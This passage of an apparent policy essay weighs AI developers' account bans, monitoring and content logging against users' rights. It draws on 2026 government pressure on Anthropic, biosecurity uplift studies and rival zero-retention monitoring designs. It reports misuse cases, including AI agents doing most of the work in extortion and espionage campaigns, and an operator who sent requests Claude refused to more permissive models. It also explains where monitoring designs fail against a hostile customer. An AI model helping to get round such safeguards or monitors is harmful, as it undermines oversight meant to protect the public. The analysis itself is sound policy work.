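The Principles do not favour banned users over everyone else. A company should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products, so a developer that never checked for attempts to build weapons would fall short too. This makes the Principles a poor guide to how much monitoring is right, but they are clearer about who should decide a dispute. According to the official commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. The company should use its complaints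 system to seek an agreed solution. If that fails, an independent third party should decide, so an appeal that ends with the developer's own staff does not meet this standard.

### When the government leans on the developer

The contract view depends on being able to tell a company's decisions from the state's. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not easily block only foreign nationals, so it cut off every customer. The justification was national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

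Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a trick for getting round the safeguards, was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A banned customer might ask Anthropic for the same kind of process. The company could correctly reply that closing one account is far less serious than switching off a model worldwide, but the laboratory loses the same tool either way.

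*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of future regulation. The ban also gave developers a reason to examine their users more closely. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer could then ask a laboratory with a foreign postdoctoral researcher for an identity check because of the government's actions.

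The government has also applied less formal pressure. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, the White House published an executive order proposing a "voluntary" framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models, with a classified threshold determining which models it covered. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order created no licensing system and could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Others thought it had created one in practice, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the withdrawal of Fable and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. In August the administration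 reportedly completed the framework but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the whole approach as a "shadow AI policy" that never spells out its rules.

American courts can treat a private company's search as a government search even when the company conducts it voluntarily. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test certain employees for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles, made clear that it wanted the tests, and wanted to share in the results. It then found the tests reasonable. The 2026 framework concerns access to models, so it does not make developers'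 monitoring a government search under *Skinner*. The case would become much more relevant if officials began to encourage developers to scan conversations and pass on what they found.

A user would first have to discover that officials were involved. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the harm. A banned AI user would have the same problem, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. So even someone who thinks only governments owe people reasons should want developers to disclose whether an official asked for a restriction, unless a court has ordered secrecy.

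Much of the official pressure on developers now favours more restriction. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. In the same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also asked about privacy policies, so the inquiry might also protect users from monitoring. Canada's government also pressed OpenAI after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

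These complaints may well be justified, but they add to a developer's existing incentive to ban too readily, while wrongly banned customers have few grounds to sue. That imbalance is probably the best argument for a duty to give reasons, and it does not depend on seeing a developer as a kind of government.

### Whether switching providers is enough

A ban does less harm when users can easily take their work to a competitor. The German supporter had a strong claim partly because his ban covered grounds across the country, and a ban from one stadium would have harmed him much less. Changing providers restores access, but it doesn't undo a police report or remove the conversations that the first developer has already read and stored. Competition may therefore justify requiring less of a developer before a ban, but not before logging or referrals to the police.

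Competitors can also restrict access at the same time. For several days in late June 2026, foreign customers who had lost Fable 5 could not simply move to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was restricting that too. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) makes a related argument about platforms that block AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. It argues that consumer choice is no remedy when a whole industry denies access. Boulos works for a company that builds such tools and would profit from the access rights the article proposes.

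Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give users a more reliable way to leave a developer. A laboratory with suitable computers can run one without any developer monitoring its use. The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones, although RUSI notes that the gap has narrowed sharply. Attackers can also switch to these models, which weakens both the case for a ban and the case for requiring developers to justify it.

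### Who could judge the reasons

A developer's duty to give users reasons achieves little if nobody can reject bad reasons. Six kinds of reviewer could judge them, and each has a different weakness.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Whom it answers to | How it could overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | All the company's records, but little of the user's life outside the service | Executives and, through them, investors | Banning people to protect the company |
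| Internal appeals team | The same records and the user's reply | The same executives | Shielding colleagues, or favouring valuable customers |
| Independent board | Whatever the developer has agreed to hand over | Its charter, and in practice its funder | Turning single cases into general policy |
| Auditors | Procedures, samples and error rates | The client, and any body that accredits them | Pushing developers towards rules that are easy to check |
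| Regulators | Anything the law lets them demand | Governments and courts | Using safety powers for political ends |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | Higher courts | Making rules for many users from one unusual dispute |

The safety team has to decide first. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence", because a provider may understand a model's general dangers and still misjudge a particular use. Wang would leave the final decision about a business's own AI actions to that business. Wang's argument cannot settle cases of suspected misuse, where the customer may be the danger, but it is a good reason to ask the laboratory what it is working on.

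An internal appeals team can correct simple mistakes quickly and cheaply. It would be more credible if it did not report to the head of the safety team and if the developer published how often it overturned a ban, but it would still work for the company whose decisions it reviewed.

The main precedent for an independent board is Meta's Oversight Board. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay by one of the Board's founding members, assesses how it has worked. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta. When Meta removed an anti-scam video made by Taiwanese authorities, for example, the Board overturned the removal and Meta complied. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, and Meta is still its only funder. The essay proposes that AI companies accept binding review from bodies that choose their own members and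 draw on an industry-wide fund.

A board of 21 people can hear only a tiny share of complaints. A board for AI would also need biologists and security experts, so more strangers would read the laboratory's research. The laboratory could reasonably accept that in order to appeal, but a user whose conversations the board chose for a general study might not accept strangers reading them.

Auditors are better at finding patterns than at deciding whether one laboratory deserved its ban. The DSA text from the Council of the European Union requires the largest services to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors may not sell the company related services for a year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The company still pays them, though the fee may not depend on the result.

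*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check AI companies' safety claims using confidential records and staff interviews, so that companies are no longer "grading their own homework". It sets out four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. The reliability of an audit of wrongful bans would therefore depend heavily on the developer's honesty and on how recently it had changed its classifiers.

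Regulators can compel disclosure and impose fines. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the powers of the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models under published law. It also warns that a developer negotiating alone with a government, without a shared industry standard, has little leverage to refuse what officials want. As an example of where this can lead, Boulos describes how American law enforcement avoided the need for warrants by buying passengers' flight data from airlines. A regulator that reviewed bans should have access to the disputed file, but no right to pass users' conversations to other agencies.

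Unlike a board set up by a company, courts can restrain the government as well as the developer. They can also act quickly, as one did over the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account. But a lawsuit is expensive, and an American user first needs a legal claim, which the contract seldom provides.

The laboratory would probably do best with an outside reviewer who could read the developer's confidential file, hear the scientists' explanation and order the account restored. Europe's certified dispute bodies come closest, but they cannot bind the developer, and it is doubtful that their remit covers private conversations with a chatbot.

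## How much weight a small chance of catastrophe can carry

The vaccine laboratory lost its account because of a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out with AI's help. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. That is enough for a supporter of deference, because rational-basis review requires only that a sensible person could believe in the danger. A supporter of proportionality wants evidence that the danger is real and that the developer's measure reduces it, which is hard to find for an event that has never happened.

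### Ten lives a year

Take some invented numbers. A biological attack would kill 10 million people, and a developer's monitoring lowers the chance of one in any given year by one in a million. On average, the monitoring saves

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10 \text{ lives a year,}$$

although in almost every actual year it saves nobody. If it lowers the chance by one in ten thousand, it saves 1,000 lives a year. If it lowers the chance by one in a hundred million, it saves 0.1, or one life a decade.

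One can convert these figures to dollars to compare them with the burden on users. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Suppose the service has 100 million users.

| Cut in the yearly chance | Lives saved a year, on average | Value per user per year |
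|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | About $80 |
| One in a million | 10 | About 80 cents |
| One in 100 million | 0.1 | Less than a cent |

Many people would let a company store their conversations for a month in return for $80 worth of safety, but few would do it for less than a cent's worth. A court applying proportionality would not put a dollar value on privacy in this way. But whatever method of weighing is used, nobody knows which row a real monitoring programme belongs in.

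Expert forecasts vary too widely to settle how much weight a small chance of catastrophe should carry. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If monitoring removed a thousandth of that risk, and the outbreak would kill 10 million people, monitoring would save on average 30 lives a year at the median forecast, half a life at the bottom of that range and 100 at the top.

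Even these figures probably overstate the developer's case for monitoring. The forecasts include laboratory accidents, which monitoring a chatbot would rarely prevent, and the thousandth is another invented number. The share of the risk that one company's monitoring removes matters as much as the size of the risk, and nobody asked the forecasters to estimate it.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. When the institute later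 put a similar question to a different panel, the median was again 0.3%. A reviewer has no good way to tell whether the first panel overrated the test's significance or the second underrated the danger.

### A ceiling of four

Alexy's weight formula avoids such figures by rating harm as light, moderate or serious, with a top value of 4. An attack that kills 10 million people scores 4, and the damage to public health that German legislators feared from cannabis can also score up to 4. This looks like a serious flaw in a tool for AI developers, who worry mainly about the larger kind of harm.

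However, Alexy's formula also limits how much doubt can reduce the weight of a harm. The weakest grade of evidence, "not evidently false", still counts for 1/4, so the formula never divides a harm by more than four. An expected-harm calculation would divide a one-in-a-million danger by a million. If the formula did not also cap the weight of a harm, whoever imagined the largest disaster would always win the argument.

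The nine-step version of the scale shows how this would happen. Alexy splits each of the three grades into three and doubles the value at every step, from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. His extreme example is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, which sets 256 against 1. An AI developer might store everyone's prompts to help prevent a catastrophe. The catastrophe scores 256, and evidence that is merely not evidently false cuts this to 64. If storage is an interference at the top of the moderate range, it scores 32, so safety outweighs privacy. On the simple three-grade scale, the same evidence cuts the catastrophe's score to 1 while a moderate interference scores 2, so privacy outweighs safety. The reviewer would reach the opposite conclusion just by changing scales, without learning anything new about the danger.

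Alexy made the values rise steeply because interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it becomes more serious. He was not writing about catastrophes. He also allows a finer scale for evidence, so a reviewer who uses nine grades of harm should use more than three grades of certainty, or the comparison will favour the developer.

It also matters whether the scale measures how bad harms are or only ranks them, a question *On Apples and Oranges* discusses. If it only ranks them, a score of 4 puts mass death in the top class but does not mean it is only four times as bad as a light harm.

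The ceiling protects against a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. A developer could say that a misused model might kill all 8 billion people, and that reporting every virology student to the police would cut the yearly chance of this by one in a billion. That would save an expected eight lives a year. Nobody can prove that the real figure is lower, and if eight lives are not enough to justify the reports, the developer can add future generations to the total.

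The ceiling is harder to defend when the evidence is good. If a developer could prove that storing everyone's prompts for a month would prevent 10 million deaths, the simple formula would still produce a tie, and hardly anyone would agree with that result. Giving the right to life a higher abstract weight would break the tie, but that weight should not be enough to justify every measure whose supporters say it would prevent deaths.

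### Waiting for certainty

Alexy's second rule requires more certainty for more serious intrusions. A developer following it could scan biology conversations because of a plausible worry, but would need more certainty to report virologists to the police.

The precautionary reply is that a developer who waits for certainty about a catastrophe may have to wait until it happens. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anthropic reasons similarly about biology. Tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The evidence for its current models is ambiguous, so, according to its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company restricted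 Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution". It acted because it no longer had evidence of safety, whereas a proportionality test would require it to point to evidence of danger.

Restrictions and monitoring also carry small chances of grave harm, and anyone who takes unlikely disasters seriously has to count these too. A filter that slows virologists might delay a vaccine, and if the delay caused twenty deaths a year on average, a filter that prevented ten would do more harm than good. A system that scans millions of conversations for signs of bioweapons could also help a repressive government look for dissidents.

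Anthropic evidently takes the burden on researchers into account. In August it loosened Fable 5's biology filter, a choice described as "access versus catastrophe" in the headline on Constantin's (2026) report, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If Anthropic were willing to accept any burden on researchers for a slightly lower risk, it would have kept the original filter.

Precaution works best as an argument for mild, temporary measures. Consistent with Alexy's rule, a developer could begin scanning on weak evidence, record what the scans catch, and after six months either publish the results or stop. Precaution does much less to justify the laboratory's ban, because even knowing for certain that bioterrorists exist would be very weak evidence that this laboratory employs one.

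### What misuse has done so far

The documented harm is mostly digital. Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it to force a ransom. A separate breach exposed about 200 of a software company's customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, according to Anthropic.

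These crimes of theft, spying and extortion have real victims, but the harm falls far short of mass casualties. In the case closest to a weapon, a group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket after using Claude to help write the rocket's software. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use.

It is unclear how much of the damage AI caused. Anthropic judges uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible, by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It believes lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is a plausible reading of the cases, but there is no comparison group of criminals working without AI. Only one case of misuse involved Fable or Mythos, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, though Fable was on sale for only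 the last three months of the period.

Government tests suggest that AI models can do more than they have done in documented crimes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The result shows what a model can do in a test, so any claim that someone will use one to attack a hospital or a power grid is a projection.

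The threat report describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the models' help was mainly clerical. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists connected with such states go to some trouble to use Anthropic's models for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, but the company does not regard them as evidence that Claude is assisting an imminent biological threat.

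### What a novice can do with a chatbot

The best direct evidence on biological uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model parts of making a virus. Roughly half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, while the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is no meaningful difference. But the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

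This result surprised the experts. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and the median virologist 40%. After learning the result, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

AI appears to help novices much more with biology problems they can solve at a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such problems from about 5% to over 17%. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach.

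A reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a desk with AI advice. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%. Bad advice from the models had probably stopped many of the others. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

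The strongest point in favour of precaution is that a reviewer who accepted only controlled experiments would always be judging outdated models. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time other researchers had fully understood the results, the models it tested were obsolete.

More recent assessments are less reassuring but also less direct. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, though it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 include a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Simulations leave open the question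 about practical skill that the 2025 trial was designed to answer. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at biology questions but still struggle to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

The head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, Ken McCallum, warned in October that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). His statement is about the future, though he may know things he cannot publish. On Alexy's scale, the claim that current models could help a would-be attacker now seems at least plausible. The claim that one developer's monitoring would stop that attacker is weaker, partly because the attacker could use another model.

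### When refused users go elsewhere

One of Anthropic's biology cases involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days and changed the platform to send requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models. The ban inconvenienced the operator but may have made no difference to the scientists.

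Open-weight models make this even easier. If nine in ten of the attackers a developer blocked could do equally well with such a model, the ten lives a year in the earlier example would fall to one. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

The capabilities of closed models can also be copied through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges for this purpose between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, and it warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Specialised biology tools may be vulnerable in another way, because coding agents might be able to recreate them from limited public information. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this. If agents can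 recreate the tools, developers will gain little by keeping them to themselves.

Monitoring is still useful. The bird flu researcher could use only weak models, at least on Anthropic's service, and got little from them. Monitoring also produces intelligence that remains useful even if the user leaves, and Anthropic has shared it with governments and other AI companies. But a developer that defends a ban by pointing to 10 million deaths should have to subtract the deaths from attacks that would go ahead anyway with someone else's model.

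### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main response to catastrophic risks should be resilience, so that society can withstand misuse whichever model the attacker uses. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures that assume AI will become uncontrollable would make matters much worse if it turns out to be an ordinary technology.

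Their warning is about policies much more drastic than account bans, and their reasons for expecting slow change apply better to hospitals than to criminals. Hospitals have to satisfy regulators and retrain staff before they adopt a new tool, while extortionists don't. Anthropic found that an attack method it first saw in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 had spread within a year to every type of attacker it investigated.

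The practical case for resilience is stronger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, recommends government teams that detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks, along with tighter oversight of laboratory equipment and dangerous materials. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Such measures work even against attackers who have never used a chatbot. They also intrude less on ordinary users, since requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers affects only people who order DNA.

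One weakness of relying on resilience is that some existing barriers may be lower than they look. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience is a poor safeguard.

In the earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The survey's summary does not separate the effects of these two measures, so it does not show whether either would be enough alone.

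Under a proportionality test, an AI developer could fairly point out that it can't make DNA suppliers check their customers. Until a legislature requires those checks, they are not a milder option open to the developer. A government would have less of an excuse for ordering developers to monitor everyone, because it could first pass a law requiring the checks.

The most capable models are still closed, which gives defenders of restriction a good answer on open-weight models too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. While the leading closed models remain ahead, these controls can keep the best help from some attackers and give governments time to build better defences.

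That advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up on the relevant task, so a restriction that depends on it should have a review date. If a free model could already answer the laboratory's questions about viral mutations as well as Fable can, Fable's refusal would protect nobody.

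## Content logging: its cost to users and whether a less intrusive means was available

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began storing every prompt and answer for at least 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had provided for zero data retention. Within three months, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced ways to look for misuse that would not give their employees access to those customers' conversations. The episode is a good case for examining necessity, the part of the proportionality test that concerns whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

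### What storage costs people who have done nothing wrong

Nobody will read most stored conversations. If the vaccine laboratory's questions were stored for 30 days and then deleted unread, it is fair to ask what the laboratory lost.

A developer does not fully control what happens to the data it logs. Even strict rules about which employees may open a file do not protect it from a court order or theft. While the New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright in 2025, a court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The suit also compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million chats, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were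 unaffected because it had never kept their data.

Storage can also interfere with a customer's duties to other people. A company that lets a new outside firm hold its data may have to notify its own customers and amend contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some businesses must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at an AI developer is unlikely to qualify.

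Questions that people stop asking are harder to measure. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for signs of this in Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He tracked monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and al-Qaeda. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on the method, and a rising trend became a falling one. Interest in terrorism also follows the news, so the timing alone doesn't prove that readers were afraid. But less sensitive articles showed no similar drop, which makes fear the likelier explanation.

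Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They collected Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble or embarrass them. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 2.2 points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

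Both studies concern government surveillance, which is presumably more frightening than an AI developer's monitoring because a government can imprison people. But a chatbot user often explains why they want the information, while a Wikipedia reader reveals only which page they opened.

There is less research on chatbot users. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users of systems such as ChatGPT for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), and found that some left out or falsified sensitive details to protect themselves. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the study was about privacy in general, not monitoring for misuse. Developers could learn more from their own records, for instance by checking whether users asked fewer questions about poisons or abortion after the storage rules changed.

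Businesses' response to the 30-day rule is more direct evidence. Many declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and some evaluators, including the ARC Prize Foundation, withheld their private test questions. These customers had secrets to protect, as the laboratory does, and were not afraid of getting into trouble.

### Why Anthropic wanted a month of data

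Anthropic introduced the rule because some attacks can't be detected from any single request, and OpenAI agrees that this is a problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together may indicate that someone is planning an attack.

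Stolen accounts are another reason to monitor traffic. A thief who uses a bank's credentials looks like the bank, and Anthropic argues that such thefts are hard to detect unless it can watch for abnormal behaviour.

The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic was already storing. Organisations with zero retention could keep it for older models but had to switch storage on to use the new ones. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. Anthropic can keep flagged data for up to two years.

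In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks". Anthropic probably believes in the rule if it accepts a commercial cost for it, but that belief is little evidence of how many attacks storage catches. Its notice to customers gives no figure, and no reason why the company needs 30 days instead of 10 or 60.

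### Two designs that keep employees out

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

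Under Anthropic's design, a bank's prompts and Claude's answers are stored in the bank's own cloud account. The bank holds the encryption keys and decides who can open the files. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of a stolen login. If it finds something, it alerts the bank, whose own employees investigate. Customers opt in separately to storing the data themselves, holding the keys, and having no human review at Anthropic.

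OpenAI's design lets the text stay on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it encrypted, with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's employees do not have. Software analyzes related conversations together. The customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the conversations. Because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero retention.

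| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company that provides the access | The customer, if it opts in | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer opts to | The customer, if it opts in | The customer |
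| What software reads | Requests and answers across the storage period | A rolling window of traffic | Related conversations |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who can read flagged text | A small group of Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

Under both designs, the developer's software can still read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because a program has to unlock a conversation to scan it. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* also notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

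OpenAI is trying to close this gap with a separate product, Private Inference. It runs the model inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, so in theory not even OpenAI's engineers can see the prompts. The company started testing it with a small group of customers in late November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

By early December neither alternative had clearly replaced the old arrangements. Anthropic's list of covered models, which includes Fable 5.2 from 9 November, still describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as something that "will roll out in phases", but the sign-up form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout as under way. OpenAI made Private Safety Processing part of a business package called Private Intelligence on 29 September, but it is unclear how many customers use it or whether OpenAI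 published the technical white paper it had promised for that month. Faisal's report on the November test cites OpenAI's product page but no paper.

### Who receives the alert

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would have suited the vaccine laboratory well. The alert about its two conversations would have gone to a colleague who knew about the cattle vaccine and could have dismissed the alert in minutes, and no stranger would have read the research.

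The design would suit an attacker just as well. If the "laboratory" were a front for people planning an outbreak, the alert would tell them that somebody had noticed. The design works against thieves and rogue employees, whom the customer also wants to catch, but it seems weak when the customer is the threat. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers who use its temporary zero-retention arrangement, but it has not explained what it will learn from an alert under the new system. Large banks are unlikely to be fronts for bioterrorists, so this weakness matters less for them than it would if Anthropic offered the same terms to everyone.

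OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act against a hostile customer. But its employees would have to decide about the laboratory without seeing what it wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under OpenAI's design, the laboratory could get that benefit only by handing over its conversations after the alert. This is better than having a stranger read them without its knowledge, though a laboratory about to lose its account would have little choice about handing them over.

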